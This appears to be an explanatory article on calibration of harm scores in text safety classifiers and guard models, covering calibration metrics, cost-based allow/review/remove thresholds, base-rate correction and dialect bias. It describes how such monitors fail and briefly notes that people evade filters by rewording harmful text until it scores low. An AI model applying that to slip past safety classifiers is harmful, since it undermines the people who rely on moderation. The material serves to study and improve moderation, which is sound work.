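# Confidence scores in text safety classifiers: how they are calibrated and how people read them

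## What a safety classifier's score means

A text safety classifier is a program that classifies writing as harmful or not under a given policy. News sites and forums use classifiers to screen readers' comments, and chatbot companies use them to check users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Most classifiers also output a harm score, usually a number between 0 and 1, which affects whether a comment appears, whether a moderator looks at it, or whether a chatbot answers.

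A harm score of 0.8 sometimes means an 80% chance that the text is harmful, but often it does not. Weather forecasters faced the same problem with their chances of rain, and one of the standard tests of such numbers comes from their work. In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, Lane (2025) counts 82 major measures of whether a classifier's stated probabilities match what happens.

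### From text to action

A comment filter shows the path at its simplest. The documentation for Coral's *Toxic Comments*, an add-on to comment software for news sites, describes a filter that sends each new comment to Perspective, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rudeness or unreasonableness likely to make someone leave a discussion. Perspective returns a score, and the filter compares it with a threshold that the site chooses, 0.8 by default. A comment below the threshold appears on the page. A comment above it brings up a warning, and the commenter may rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, it goes to a queue where a moderator decides, with the score on view. (Perspective itself is about to disappear: Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* keeps it running only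 until December 31, 2026.)

Chatbots more often rely on a guard model, which is a safety classifier built from a language model. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and influential one from Meta. The model receives the conversation and a written policy divided into categories such as violence or criminal planning. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and if the output is "unsafe", it also lists the categories violated. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Only the answer is unsafe, so the same model has to classify the question and answer separately. The harm score comes from the probability that the model assigns to its first word.

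The rules for acting on a score are designed separately from the classifier that produces it. *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) describes an input filter for Bangla-language chatbots that uses a small statistical classifier rather than a language model. The classifier divides probability among three labels: unsafe, safe, and "safe-sensitive" (a harmless request on a delicate subject). The filter refuses a request if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it computes an uncertainty score, 1 minus the probability of the most likely label, and marks the request for review if that score is at least 0.45. It passes all other requests to the chatbot.

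The filter refuses a request with probabilities of 0.45 for unsafe, 0.50 for safe and 0.05 for safe-sensitive, even though "safe" is the most likely label. This is intentional, because Hassan and Hossain chose the thresholds on a set of development examples to catch unsafe requests without too many wrong refusals. They also keep a stricter setting of 0.35 for operators who want to catch more. The right threshold depends on what an operator will tolerate, so it need not be the point where a request becomes more likely to be harmful than safe.

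Scoring a chatbot's reply is more complicated because the reply arrives a piece at a time. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a guard model that gives a new probability of harm at every token (a word or part of a word). Using a single threshold would trigger flags on isolated spikes, while requiring a long run of high scores would miss short harmful replies. The guard therefore flags a reply after one very high score or two consecutive high scores, and the flag stays on. *HaloGuard 2.0* points out that rules requiring long runs can still do well on benchmarks, since most test sets contain few short harmful replies.

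### Four readings of one number

If a classifier gives the sentence "I f---ing love you man" a score of 0.8, it is still unclear what that number measures. The documentation for the forum software Discourse gives this sentence as an example of a post that Perspective's standard toxicity model would flag but its severe-toxicity model would not.

The score might be the probability that the text breaks a policy. If so, a competent reviewer should find that about 80% of texts with this score break it. Whether this sentence is a violation depends on the policy. It almost certainly is one on a site that bans swearing, but almost certainly isn't on a site that bans only abuse.

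The score might instead be the share of readers who would object. Perspective's documentation, in a passage that a user quoted on GitHub, explains a score of 0.8 as 8 people in 10 finding the comment toxic. The user asked whether scores from another family of models meant the same thing or measured the extent of the toxicity, and was told that they were probabilities. The extent of the toxicity is its severity, meaning how bad the content is if it is harmful. Gravity Forms' *Moderation Add-On Settings Reference* invites that reading of the same Perspective score, with a scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic". A few readers might object to the swearing in the example, but hardly any would consider it as serious as a threat.

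Last, the score may measure only how closely a text matches labeled examples. Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, once described its toxicity score in terms of similarity to comments that people had called toxic. An affectionate sentence containing a swear word may match such comments fairly well. As an illustration, under a policy against abuse, that sentence might plausibly score 0.05 for the probability of a violation, 0.2 for the share of people who would object, 0.1 for severity and 0.8 for the match. Some scales combine several of these meanings. Vuukle's *Auto-moderation (toxicity & spam)* runs from "definitely fine" to "definitely bad", where "definitely" expresses certainty and "bad" expresses severity.

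In real data also, the share of readers who object to a comment does not always match how severe they find it. In the survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants labelled 53% of the comments "not toxic", 39% slightly or moderately toxic, and 8% very or extremely toxic. Yet 85% of the comments drew some form of disagreement. That is a low bar for disagreement, but it still shows that a middling score could mean either that everyone finds a comment mildly rude or that half the readers find it vile.

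How a score is read determines what evidence would show it to be wrong. A probability of violation must agree with the verdicts of people applying the policy, an estimate of the share of readers who would object must agree with a poll of readers, and a severity score must agree with ratings of harm. A score for strength of match only needs to put texts in a sensible order. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) left commercial moderation services out of their tests because outsiders could not simply interpret those scores as probabilities.

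### Calibration

If a harm score is meant as a probability, it also gives a confidence, which is the stated chance that the chosen label is correct. With two labels and a cut-off at 0.5, a harm score of p gives a confidence of p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. For example, a harm score of 0.3 means 70% confidence in the label "safe".

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with how often it is right. In symbols:

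P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every value of p.

If a classifier is well calibrated, 80% of the items it labels with 80% confidence should have the right label, and the same should hold at every other confidence level. Calibration is a property of groups, so a single text can't confirm or refute a confidence of 70%, because its label is either right or wrong. Lane notes that ten items at 70% confidence are perfectly calibrated if seven are correct, although each item alone has an error of 0.3 or 0.7.

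A stricter version of calibration requires the harm score itself to match the frequency of harm: P(harmful | score = s) = s. A classifier's confidence can be calibrated even when its harm scores are not. Suppose that 70% of the texts scored 0.8 are harmful, as are 10% of the texts scored 0.2. The classifier labels the first group "harmful" and is right 70% of the time, and it labels the second "safe" and is right 90% of the time. Its confidence is 80% in both cases. If the groups are of equal size, their average accuracy is also 80%, so the confidence is calibrated, but both harm scores are too high. Anyone who acts on the harm score directly needs the stricter version.

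A reliability diagram shows how well a classifier is calibrated. The analyst groups items with similar confidence into bins, then plots each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated classifier's points lie along the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, because accuracy is lower than confidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. For a two-label classifier, the horizontal axis starts at 0.5 because confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, which is never less than half.

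### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one figure. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin counting in proportion to its size:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of items in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 items with 95% confidence and gets 80 right, then labels another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 55 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05. Each bin holds half of the items, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10. This means the stated confidence differs from the accuracy by ten percentage points on average. ECE doesn't show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. If this one had got 65 of the second 100 right, it would have been underconfident on those items, but the ECE would still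 be 0.10.

ECE is popular because it is easy to compute and explain, but it is also easy to get wrong, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a bin. If the second hundred items in the example had 75 correct labels, both gaps would be 0.15, in opposite directions, and the ECE would also be 0.15. But if all 200 items were put in one wide bin, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 77.5%, and the ECE would be zero. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives a similar case, with scores of 0.35 and 0.65 that share a bin where the true frequency is one half. Errors can also cancel out inside a narrow bin if a classifier is overconfident about one kind of text and underconfident about another.

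Narrower bins reduce the cancelling but leave fewer items in each. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives a toy example in which nine items spread over ten bins leave five bins empty and two with a single item. Sparse bins push ECE upwards because chance deviations in either direction count as error. If a perfectly calibrated classifier has ten items in a bin at 70% confidence, the expected result is seven correct, but six or eight is common, and the average gap between accuracy and confidence from chance alone is about 0.11. With a thousand items, it falls to about 0.01. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) studies how the bias of binned estimates depends on the sample size and the number of bins. Because of this bias, an ECE from 200 texts is not comparable with one from 20,000.

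Bins that each hold the same number of items help somewhat, but the analyst still chooses how to bin. According to a review quoted in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), this choice "enables the analyst to fudge results", on purpose or not. Computing expected calibration error (ECE) in more than one way is a sensible precaution. In *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark of content moderators, Hu (2026) computed it with both equal-width and equal-count bins and got the same ordering of models.

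Lane lists another weakness of binned calibration error that matters a great deal where harm is rare. If a classifier gives a large group of texts a harm score of 0.001 and 1% of them are harmful, the score is ten times too low. This adds only 0.009 to a binned calibration error on the harm score, which would be too small to notice in most tables.

### Brier score and log loss

For these reasons, researchers usually report ECE alongside two measures that don't need bins. Here p is the harm score and y is the true label, which is 1 if the text is harmful and 0 if it is not.

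Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Log loss = −average of [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Lower is better for both. Unlike ECE, both are also strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected result only by stating the true probability.

A drawback of these scores is that they mix calibration with other things. For the original 200 items, with 80 correct in one group and 55 in the other, the Brier score is 0.216. The squared calibration gaps contribute an average of 0.0125. Stating the overall accuracy of 67.5% as the confidence for every item would score 0.219, from which we subtract 0.016 because the classifier's accuracy differs between the two groups. The total is 0.0125 + 0.219 − 0.016 = 0.216. Most of this score therefore reflects how often the classifier is wrong and how poorly its confidence separates right labels from wrong ones, rather than calibration.

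Log loss differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalises confident mistakes. A wrong label at 95% confidence has a Brier score of 0.90 and a log loss of 3.0. At 99.9% confidence, the Brier score rises only to just under 1, while log loss rises to 6.9 and has no upper limit. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 guard models. Two of them, NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4, have almost the same average ECE (0.126 and 0.127) but log losses of 0.50 and 1.69. Llama Guard 4 probably makes more of its errors at extreme confidence, which hardly affects ECE. However, a few wrongly labelled test items can dominate log loss, and safety datasets contain many debatable labels.

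### Why a calibrated classifier can be useless

Suppose 3% of the comments on a site are harmful, and a classifier gives every comment a harm score of 0.03. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, since 3% of the comments with that score are harmful, but it is useless because it gives harmful and safe comments the same score. It lacks discrimination, the ability to rank harmful texts above safe ones. Now suppose another classifier gives every harmful comment 0.2 and every safe one 0.1. These scores are badly wrong as probabilities, but a threshold of 0.15 separates the harmful comments from the safe ones without error.

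The same split appears in real guard models, in milder form. In tests by Lek and colleagues, the largest Qwen3Guard model was best on average at ranking harmful texts above safe ones, scoring 94.1 out of 100 on a standard measure, with an ECE of 0.138. Llama Guard 3 ranked texts less well, scoring 87.3, but was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.095. The better choice depends on the use. A site that adjusts its own threshold by trial and error mostly needs discrimination, while a moderator who reads "80%" on a screen also needs calibration. Calibration is easier to fix afterwards than discrimination. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one fitted number, changes the confidence without changing the ranking.

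### False alarms, misses and the base rate

A threshold turns scores into decisions, which can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a safe text that the classifier flags, and a miss is a harmful text that it lets through. In Hu's examples, two models flagged a sentence about how hard, and how freeing, it was to come out to one's parents, while another model let through "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe texts that get flagged, and the miss rate is the share of harmful texts that do not. Overall accuracy doesn't show these rates separately. In Hu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B, a small general-purpose language model, had a false-alarm rate of 85% and a miss rate of 8%, while the similar-sized OLMo-2-7B had rates of 10% and 54%.

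Hu also computes ECE separately for harmful and safe texts, and reports 0.03 and 0.73 for Llama-3.1-8B. These split figures mostly describe the direction of a model's errors, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show a difference. If it gives 0.8 to a group of texts, of which 80% are harmful, it labels them all harmful. Its accuracy is then 100% on the harmful texts and 0% on the safe ones, so the gaps between score and accuracy are 0.2 and 0.8.

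The chance that a flagged text is harmful depends on the base rate, the share of harmful texts in the traffic. In the same tests, GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, had a false-alarm rate of 5.7% and a miss rate of 24.9%. On a test set that is half harmful, about 93% of its flags would be correct. If the same error rates held on a site where 1% of texts are harmful, it would flag about 75 harmful texts and 564 safe ones out of every 10,000. About 12% of its flags would be correct.

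Calibration also depends on the base rate of harmful text. If a score of 0.8 is accurate on a balanced test set, the odds of harm at that score are 4 to 1. In traffic where only 1% of texts are harmful, but the kinds of harmful and safe text are the same, those odds shrink by a factor of 99, and the true probability of harm at that score is about 4%. Most benchmark results for calibration come from test sets with far more harmful text than ordinary traffic, so a good ECE on a benchmark is weak evidence about calibration on a live service until someone checks the scores against that service's own texts.

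### Setting uncertain items aside

An operator can automate a classifier's confident decisions and pass the rest to people. The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among the automated items (risk) against the fraction of items that stay automated (coverage). To draw the curve, an analyst ranks the items by confidence, removes the least confident ones step by step, and recalculates the error rate each time.

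In the 200-item example, automating every decision leaves 65 errors, a risk of 32.5%. Setting aside the 100 items at 60% confidence leaves 20 errors in the other 100, so the risk is 20% at 50% coverage. Setting aside a random half would leave the risk at about 32.5%. Setting items aside by confidence lowers the risk only because the classifier is wrong more often where its confidence is lower.

Hu measured such gains for six general-purpose models. At 50% coverage, the risk fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B and from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. OLMo-2-7B still had a risk of 24.7%, although its ECE was among the lowest of the six. Temperature scaling cannot lower this risk because it doesn't change the order of the items. The curve also doesn't cover the items set aside, whose results depend on the reviewers.

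### Two kinds of uncertainty

A harm score near 0.5 can have different causes. Uncertainty is usually divided into aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in what is being judged, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces the words to the Latin for dice and the Greek for knowledge. For a safety classifier, aleatoric uncertainty lies in the text or the policy. "I f---ing love you man" may be warm or sarcastic, and a rule against "offensive language" may leave unclear whether it counts. More examples like it will not settle either point. Unfamiliar slang causes epistemic uncertainty, since a classifier can learn what a word means from enough labelled uses.

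The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty can shift. A coin toss is the standard example of pure chance, but someone who knew the coin's exact motion could predict the result better than chance. Similarly, the swearing is no longer ambiguous if the classifier can see the earlier messages between two friends. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) concludes that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource, such as more data or more information about each item. The model is also a resource, since a classifier too simple to represent sarcasm will stay uncertain however many examples it sees. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) shows that schools of thought disagree about which kind of uncertainty this is.

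"More data" can mean more from the same source or data from a new one. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that some ignorance can be reduced only with data from a different source. Bangla, for example, is written in Bangla script, in Roman letters, mixed with English and in regional dialects, and Hassan and Hossain warn that a filter may treat an unfamiliar form as a sign of risk. If a filter has never seen a dialect, training it on another million comments in standard script would do little to improve how it scores that dialect.

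The score does not distinguish these cases. A developer who finds many texts near 0.5 has to read some of them to learn whether to add more labels, text from other communities, or the surrounding conversation, or to write a clearer rule.

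## How calibrated probabilities guide decisions to allow, review or remove

### The removal threshold

A calibrated harm score lets an operator compare actions by their expected cost. Let p be the probability that a text is harmful, C_fn the cost of a miss and C_fp the cost of a false alarm, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Allowing the text costs p × C_fn on average, and removing it costs (1 − p) × C_fp. Removal is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_fp is less than p × C_fn, which rearranges to:

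p > C_fp / (C_fn + C_fp)

If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm (C_fn = 5, C_fp = 1), the removal threshold is 1/6, or about 0.167. A comment with a 30% chance of being harmful is probably safe, but it should still be removed, because the expected loss is 1.5 for allowing it and only 0.7 for removing it. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives a similar example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

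Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the operator doesn't have to express them in money. This ratio gives the threshold as odds, which must be converted to a probability. A worked example in the documentation for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, gives 1/5 for costs of 5 and 1, but those are the odds, and the equivalent probability is 1/6.

The harm from an error can also vary with the severity of the text. If missing a threat is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and missing an insult is twice as bad, the thresholds are about 0.02 for threats and 0.33 for insults. A score that already mixes severity with probability can't go into the formula, because it would count severity twice.

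### Adding human review

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, uses the same losses and adds a third action, sending the text to a human reviewer, with a fixed loss of 0.5. Allowing a text has an expected loss of 5p, which is below 0.5 when p is below 0.1. Removing it has an expected loss of 1 − p, which is below 0.5 when p is above 0.5. The policy with the lowest expected loss is therefore to allow below 0.1, review from 0.1 to 0.5, and remove above 0.5.

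| Probability of harm | Cost of allowing | Cost of review | Cost of removing | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.95 | Allow |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Allow or review |
| 0.167 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.83 | Review |
| 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | Review |
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Review or remove |
| 0.80 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Remove |

Review saves the most at a probability of 0.167, where either automatic action would cost 0.83. At 0.5, where the label is least certain, review saves nothing compared with removal. Sending reviewers the items with the lowest confidence is therefore wrong when the two kinds of error have different costs. Yadav recommends ranking items by the expected cost of the better automatic action, which here is the smaller of 5p and 1 − p. Review would never be worthwhile if it cost more than 0.83.

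The flat cost is accurate only if reviewers are always right. If they miss 10% of harmful texts and wrongly remove 5% of safe ones, review costs 0.5 + 0.5p + 0.05(1 − p), and the range in which it is the best action shrinks to between about 0.12 and 0.31. Most of the loss is at the upper end, where texts are more likely to be harmful and reviewers are therefore more likely to miss one, which costs more than wrongly removing a safe text.

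The costs are hard to estimate. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of a review by multiplying reviewers' time by their hourly pay, and the cost of an error from the customers a company would lose. By these estimates, a review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. If all errors cost the same, trusting a label is cheaper on average than reviewing it when the chance that it is wrong is below 0.64, that is, when confidence is above 0.36. Bachar and colleagues instead tuned the cut-off on held-out data, and the best value was near 0.5.

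Part of the gap may come from their cost formula, which adds the full cost of every error that gets through and also subtracts the full cost of every error a reviewer catches. This counts the same saving twice, and with calibrated scores it would put the cut-off at 0.68. Elkan warns about this kind of mistake, where someone measures entries in the same cost table from different baselines.

### How overconfident scores misplace texts

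An overconfident classifier pushes scores towards 0 and 1, which can move them out of the range for review. If a text with a true probability of 0.2 gets a score of 0.05, the policy allows it at an expected loss of 1.0, whereas review has a loss of 0.5. If a text with a true probability of 0.3 gets a score of 0.6, the policy removes it at an expected loss of 0.7. These errors also shorten the review queue, which may look like an improvement.

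Yadav audited a commercial model on 142,658 online comments from the Civil Comments dataset, which records the share of raters who called each comment toxic. Among comments the model scored at 0.97, the average share was 0.49. A raw score of 0.5 corresponded to about 0.24 after recalibration. Yadav treats the share of raters as the probability of harm, which is debatable when raters disagree. Under that assumption, comments with raw scores from 0.5 to 0.97 have true probabilities of roughly 0.24 to 0.49, so the three-action policy would remove all of them when it should send them to review.

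An inaccurate score does the most harm when the true probability is far on the other side of a threshold. Removing a comment whose true probability is 0.24 has an expected loss of 0.76, compared with 0.5 for review. If the true probability is 0.49, the expected loss from removal is 0.51, only slightly more than for review.

Miscalibration can also help by accident. In Yadav's tests, sending reviewers the comments with raw scores nearest 0.5 worked well because their true probabilities were not far from 0.167. After recalibration, choosing the comments nearest 0.5 did slightly worse than choosing at random. An operator who recalibrates a model but keeps the old escalation rule may therefore make the system worse.

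### Correcting for the base rate

Bayes' rule corrects a calibrated score for a change in the base rate. It is simplest in odds:

odds of harm at a score = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

A score's likelihood ratio is how many times more often harmful texts get that score than safe texts do. Multiplying it by the base-rate odds gives the odds that a text with that score is harmful. On a test set that is half harmful, the base-rate odds are 1 to 1. A calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 9. If 1% of live traffic is harmful, the base-rate odds are 1 to 99, and the odds at that score are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8.3%. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, the odds are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%.

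For any score s that is calibrated at base rate b, the corrected score s′ at a new base rate b′ satisfies:

s′/(1 − s′) = s/(1 − s) × [b′/(1 − b′)] ÷ [b/(1 − b)]

Elkan proves an equivalent formula. A text that scored 0.9 on the balanced test seemed certain to be removed, but its corrected probability of being harmful is 8.3%, so under the three-action policy, allowing it has the lowest expected loss. With 1% harmful traffic, review should start at an uncorrected score of about 0.917 and removal at 0.99. With 0.1%, the two cut-offs are about 0.991 and 0.999. Nearly all the decisions then depend on scores at the very top of the scale, where a small error in the score causes a large error in the odds.

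The correction needs an estimate of the live base rate, which requires labels for a random sample of traffic. At a base rate of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 texts would contain only about ten harmful ones.

The correction also assumes that only the proportion of harmful texts changes, while the texts within each class stay the same. People who want to evade a filter change the harmful texts by rewording them until they score low. New topics can change the safe texts. If a war or an election triples the share of safe texts that score around 0.9, the likelihood ratio at that score falls from 9 to 3, and the probability of harm in traffic that is 1% harmful falls from 8.3% to 2.9%. The assumption may also fail because test designers often pick difficult safe examples for the benchmark, while most safe traffic is bland. In that case the correction would underestimate the probability of harm at high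 scores.

### Opposite errors in different groups

The errors that cancel out within a bin may belong to different groups of writers. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.3 to 100 texts in each of two dialects, and 5 of these texts are harmful in dialect A and 55 in dialect B. The score is perfectly calibrated overall, because 60 of the 200 texts are harmful. But a site without reviewers that removes every text that scores above 0.167 would remove 95 safe texts in dialect A to catch 5 harmful ones.

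Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, found that one filter's errors went in opposite directions depending on the dialect. They used a language model to rewrite 4,616 image-generator prompts in five English dialects, keeping the content the same. NSFW-T, an open-source text filter, flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard American English, 43.8% in Chicano English and 8.0% in Jamaican English. A description of an unmade bed and an open laptop scored 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English. OpenAI's Moderation API caught 30.0% of the harmful prompts in standard English but only 25.4% in Jamaican English.

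These error rates also bear on calibration. Calibrated scores must average to the share of prompts that are harmful, and that share was the same in each dialect. NSFW-T's scores averaged about 0.14 higher in Chicano English than in standard English, so they can't be calibrated for both. The dialect prompts were machine-written, which may exaggerate the dialect's features, although Kim and colleagues translated them back and found that the meaning had hardly changed.

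Studies of natural text are harder to interpret. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that the toxicity model toxic-bert scored African American English 1.8 times as high on average as standard English. Some of this gap could reflect real differences between the samples. Accurate labels would show how much, but labels can have the same bias. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a study in which raters with more racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. A classifier that reproduces such labels can look perfectly calibrated in every dialect when it is tested against them.

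### Why calibrated groups have unequal error rates

An operator could calibrate the scores separately for each group, so that a score of 0.3 means the same thing in both dialects, but the error rates would generally still differ. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, illustrate this with rain. A forecaster who can't tell in advance which days in a city will be dry gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight of them. Another city gets a 20% chance on each of ten days, and it rains on two. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but with a cut-off of 0.5, every dry day in the first city is a false alarm and no dry day in the second is.

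Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a general version. They ask for calibration within each group, and also for harmful texts to have the same average score in both groups, and safe texts likewise. (Their own example is COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending.) Call the average score x for harmful texts and y for safe ones. In a group with base rate b, calibration makes the overall average score equal to b, so:

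b = b × x + (1 − b) × y

If two groups have different base rates, the same x and y must satisfy this equation for two values of b. That is possible only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even approximate fairness requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reaches a similar result for decisions at a threshold. If v is the share of flags that are correct, then:

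false-alarm rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose that in each of two communities, 80% of flags are correct and the classifier misses 25% of harmful texts. If 10% of texts are harmful in the first community and 20% in the second, the false-alarm rates have to be 2.1% and 4.7%. People who write safe texts in the second community will have them flagged more than twice as often.

Scores can be calibrated without having equal v. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) shows that such scores can sometimes give equal error rates at one shared cut-off. For example, suppose a filter catches 80% of harmful texts and flags 20% of safe ones in each of the same two communities. In the community where 10% of texts are harmful, 31% of flagged texts and 3% of unflagged texts are harmful. In the community where 20% are harmful, the figures are 50% and 6%. If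 each text's score is the figure for its community and flag status, the scores are calibrated, and a cut-off of 0.167 reproduces the original flags with equal error rates.

The drawback is that each community now has only two possible scores, and a flag is less reliable in one community than in the other. The approach also depends on having a single cut-off. Under the three-action policy, flagged texts from the 10% community would go to review, while those from the 20% community would be on the border of removal. An operator can therefore sometimes have both calibration and equal error rates, but only by designing the scores around one particular decision.

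### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues respond to the conflict by strengthening calibration instead of equalising errors. Calibration on a few broad groups is weak, because a classifier can satisfy it by giving every text in a group the group's average. Multicalibration requires scores to be approximately calibrated in every group of a large chosen family. The groups may overlap, so the family could include comments in African American English, comments about religion, and comments that are both. The original algorithm looks for a group and a score range where scores don't match outcomes, corrects them, and repeats until no large mismatch is left. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this need not make the predictions less accurate overall.

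Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, tested a version of multicalibration on a toxicity classifier, using eight groups of comments defined by the identities they mention. The worst group's calibration error, measured with a smoothed variant of expected calibration error (ECE), fell from 0.119 to 0.025. Correcting only the average score in each group reduced it to 0.071. Much of the improvement therefore came from correcting errors at particular score levels.

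Multicalibration is not always worth the effort. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 45,000 runs of multicalibration algorithms and concludes that models with good overall calibration tend to be fairly well calibrated within groups too. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities, sometimes did nearly as well as these algorithms, which were sensitive to their settings and worked best with plenty of data. Results from Meta are more favourable. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) found that their method did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24 of 27 live models, but they don't report results for moderation models separately.

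Multicalibration does not resolve the conflict over error rates. It also takes the labels as given, so it will reproduce raters' prejudice against a dialect. It protects only groups that the available data can identify, and someone has to choose them. MCGrad makes this choice easier by searching for groups within a list of features, but the features still have to capture what matters. Small communities may have too few labelled texts for any correction to be reliable. The guarantee also covers only the population that supplied the data. When Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that MCGrad had made worse, they mostly found mistakes in the data set-up, such as training and test sets from different populations.

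### Whether a tuned threshold is enough

An operator who tunes a cut-off for the lowest total cost on labelled texts, much as Hassan and Hossain tuned theirs, may seem to need only a good ranking. Elkan supports this for naive Bayes classifiers, an older type whose probabilities are usually far too extreme but whose ranking tends to be right. For one classifier with fixed costs, stable traffic and a representative labelled sample, a good ranking and a tuned cut-off are enough. Tuning in effect calibrates the classifier at a single point, by finding the score at which the true probability is 0.167. (Conformal methods also set cut-offs from labelled data, but to guarantee an average error rate instead of to minimise cost.)

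Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that the best classifier depends on costs and base rates only through the ratio of base rate times cost for the two classes. A tuned cut-off therefore stays valid as long as this ratio is roughly stable. If 1% of traffic is harmful, and a miss has a cost of 5 and a false alarm a cost of 1, the ratio is (0.01 × 5) / (0.99 × 1), or about 0.05. If the base rate of harmful traffic doubles and the cost of a miss halves, the ratio barely changes and the old cut-off still works. If only the base rate doubles, the cut-off should fall.

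Calibration is more useful when an operator often changes how serious it considers each type of error. After a single change, an operator that kept the labelled sample can simply tune the cut-off again. But a platform might weigh errors differently for threats and insults, for children and adults, and for public posts and private messages. Tuning a cut-off for every combination would require labelled examples of each. With calibrated probabilities, the platform can calculate each cut-off from the formula, provided that the probabilities are calibrated for those kinds of text.

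Ranking also fails when scores come from several classifiers. If 0.7 from a spam model means a 20% chance of a violation and 0.4 from a harassment model means 60%, a review queue sorted by raw score puts the less likely violation first, even if each model ranks its own texts perfectly. The two dialects that shared a score of 0.3 cause the same problem within one classifier, since no single cut-off can treat both correctly. When a new version replaces a model, a cut-off tuned for the old scores may correspond to a different probability of violation.

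Tuning a cut-off does not help a moderator who sees "97% toxic" beside a comment and cannot know that the model's score of 0.97 corresponds to a calibrated probability of about 0.49.

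## How confidence estimates are obtained and corrected

### The output layer of a conventional classifier

A figure like "97% toxic" can come from several places. In a conventional classifier, the last step reduces the text to one raw score z, which can be any positive or negative number. The output layer then turns z into a harm score s with the sigmoid function:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A raw score z of 0 gives a harm score s of 0.5, while 2 gives 0.88 and −2 gives 0.12. If s is read as a probability, z is the natural logarithm of the odds of harm, s/(1 − s), so it is also called the log-odds. The classifier already computes s, so reading it requires no extra computation, but the operator needs a model or service that returns it.

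This formula does not guarantee that s is a true probability. Training usually minimises log loss, which should favour accurate probabilities. But a large model can learn to label almost every training text correctly, and then reduce the loss further just by moving its raw scores further from zero. If every training text is labelled correctly with a raw score of 2 or −2, the log loss is 0.127. Doubling the raw scores cuts it to 0.018, although the model labels no more texts correctly than before. The model does make mistakes on new texts, so the more extreme scores are overconfident there.

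A classifier can also be confidently wrong because it has learned the wrong cue. In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues warn that toxicity models may rely on words or dialect features that were correlated with toxic labels in the training data. Such a model may give a high toxicity score to a reclaimed slur or to a comment that argues against abuse.

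### Probabilities of the answer words

A guard model computes a raw score for every token it could write next. To get a harm score, the analyst keeps only the raw scores for the two answer words and renormalises them, as Liu and colleagues did for the guard models they tested:

s = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe))

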